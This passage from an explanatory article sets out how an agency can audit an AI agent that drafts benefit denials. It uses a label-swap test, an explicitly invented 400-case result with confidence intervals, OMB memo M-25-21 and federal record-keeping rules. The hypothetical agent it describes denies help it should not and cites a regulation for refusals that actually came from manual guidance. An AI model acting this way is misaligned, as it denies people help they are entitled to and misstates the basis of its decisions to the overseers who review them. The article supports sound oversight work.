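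An auditor can catch drafts that cite a regulation for a result that came from the manual by removing the manual passage and running the file again. Suppose the draft refuses 26 hours of help and cites only the regulation, which says the agency will pay for "reasonable" help. If the agent approves the 26 hours once the manual's limit is removed, the refusal came from that limit. The limit may be acceptable as an interpretation of "reasonable" if the letter presents it as one.

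### An invented result: 400 matched cases

In a hypothetical test, an auditor writes 400 cases, each with a good reason to depart from a limit. The auditor runs each case through the agent twice, labeling the limit "regulation" in one run and "manual" in the other. Only final refusals are counted, so a draft that refers the case to a supervisor does not count as a refusal.

| | Denied under the manual label | Not denied under the manual label |
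|---|---|---|
| Denied under the regulation label | 300 | 14 |
| Not denied under the regulation label | 10 | 76 |

The agent reached the same result under both labels in 376 of the 400 cases. It denied 14 applicants only when the limit was labeled a regulation, and 10 only when it was labeled part of the manual. In total, it denied 314 cases under the regulation label and 310 under the manual label, a difference of 1 percentage point.

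Chance could easily produce a difference that small. Because each case appears under both labels, only the cases that changed contribute to the difference. With *b* = 14, *c* = 10 and *n* = 400, the standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary between audits of this size, is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = √(24 − 0.04) / 400 ≈ 0.0122

or about 1.2 points. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result, which gives roughly −1.4 to 3.4 points. The interval includes zero, so the audit finds no sign that the agent separates regulations from manuals. Tossing a coin 24 times would produce a split at least as uneven as 14 to 10 more than half the time.

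The interval is also narrow enough to be informative. Even at its upper end, the label would raise the denial rate by less than four percentage points, whereas an agent that understood the difference between guidance and rules would deny nearly everyone under one label and almost no one under the other.

An agent that passes might deny 340 cases only under the regulation label and 4 only under the manual label, a difference of 84 points with an interval of about 80 to 88. The agency should choose its passing mark before it sees any results. It might require the lower end of the interval to be above 70 points and also limit denials under the manual label, since each of those refuses someone whose good reason a supervisor should have seen.

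The difference alone doesn't show which mistake the agent makes. In the failed audit, 310 of 400 people with good reasons lost because of the manual, so the agent mostly treats guidance as law. Another agent could have the same 1-point difference while denying almost nobody under either label, which would mean it treats regulations as advice. The agency would need to correct the two agents in opposite directions.

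A language model can give different answers to an identical file, so the auditor should run some files twice without changing the label. If the answers change in about 6 percent of these files, ordinary variation could account for all 24 changes. The auditor should also count the different passages used in the cases. If 400 cases rest on only 20 passages, one misread passage affects 20 cases and the formula gives too narrow an interval, so it is better to write more passages than more applicants.

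### What federal rules require

The main federal requirements are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. OMB treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights or safety. That would normally cover an agent that drafts benefit denials. Agencies had a year to adopt seven minimum practices for such systems. They must test the system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it afterwards and train the people who operate it. They must also provide human oversight, offer affected people a remedy or appeal, and take account of feedback from users and the public. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system but must explain why in writing.

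An agency that can't inspect a vendor's model can still test it by sending it queries and examining the answers, which is all the label swap requires.

None of the seven practices mentions the legal status of an agent's sources. An agency could try to satisfy the testing requirement by comparing the agent's drafts with past decisions. If the agency's examiners had long treated the manual as law, an agent that did the same would get an excellent score. The memorandum is also internally binding guidance, so a claimant probably couldn't sue to make an agency follow it.

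### Could an auditor find the sources?

To check a real decision a year later, an auditor needs to know which passages the agent saw. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, a 2026 memo to all agencies, explains when the law requires them to keep such material. Whether it counts as a federal record depends largely on what the agency does with it, such as relying on it in a decision, circulating it or putting it into an agency system. Using an AI platform doesn't create a record by itself.

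| Material | Likely a federal record? |
|---|---|
| A draft saved in an agency system and used for official business | Yes |
| A prompt saved in an agency system and used officially | Yes |
| An audit trail that the agency captures and uses for official business | Yes |
| Code written by or for the agency | Yes |
| A log of searches that one employee keeps only as a reminder | No |
| Text that stays on a vendor's platform | Not necessarily |

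The memo's examples don't include the list of passages that a search returned. An agency could reasonably treat that list as a record, because the agent's draft depended on it and the decision depended on the draft. But the National Archives also says that some AI records are "intermediary" and that agencies may destroy them once they have created the next record. An agency might classify the list as intermediary and delete it as soon as the draft exists. The auditor would then have the denial and its citations but couldn't tell whether the agent ever saw the regulation that should have prevailed.

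The memo gives agencies grounds to keep more records, because it says their record policies must protect the legal and financial rights of people the agencies affect and allow proper scrutiny by Congress. It also suggests that an agency may require staff who handle freedom of information requests to save the prompts they use to find documents, in case they have to explain the search in court. A claimant who appeals a denial has at least as good a reason to want the search behind it explained.

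*LawCompass* (2026), a legal research system, gives each source a numbered tag and lists it in a catalogue with details such as its legal rank. The model may cite only sources in that catalogue. An agency could save the same kind of catalogue with every draft. It should include passages that the agent saw but didn't cite, because a regulation the agent missed will be among them. The agency should also save the agent's instructions, the model version, and the text and label of each passage as they were when the agent wrote the draft. If the agency later corrects a label from "regulation" to "manual", an auditor who checks only the current document store will see the correct label and be unable to explain a denial that relied on the old one.
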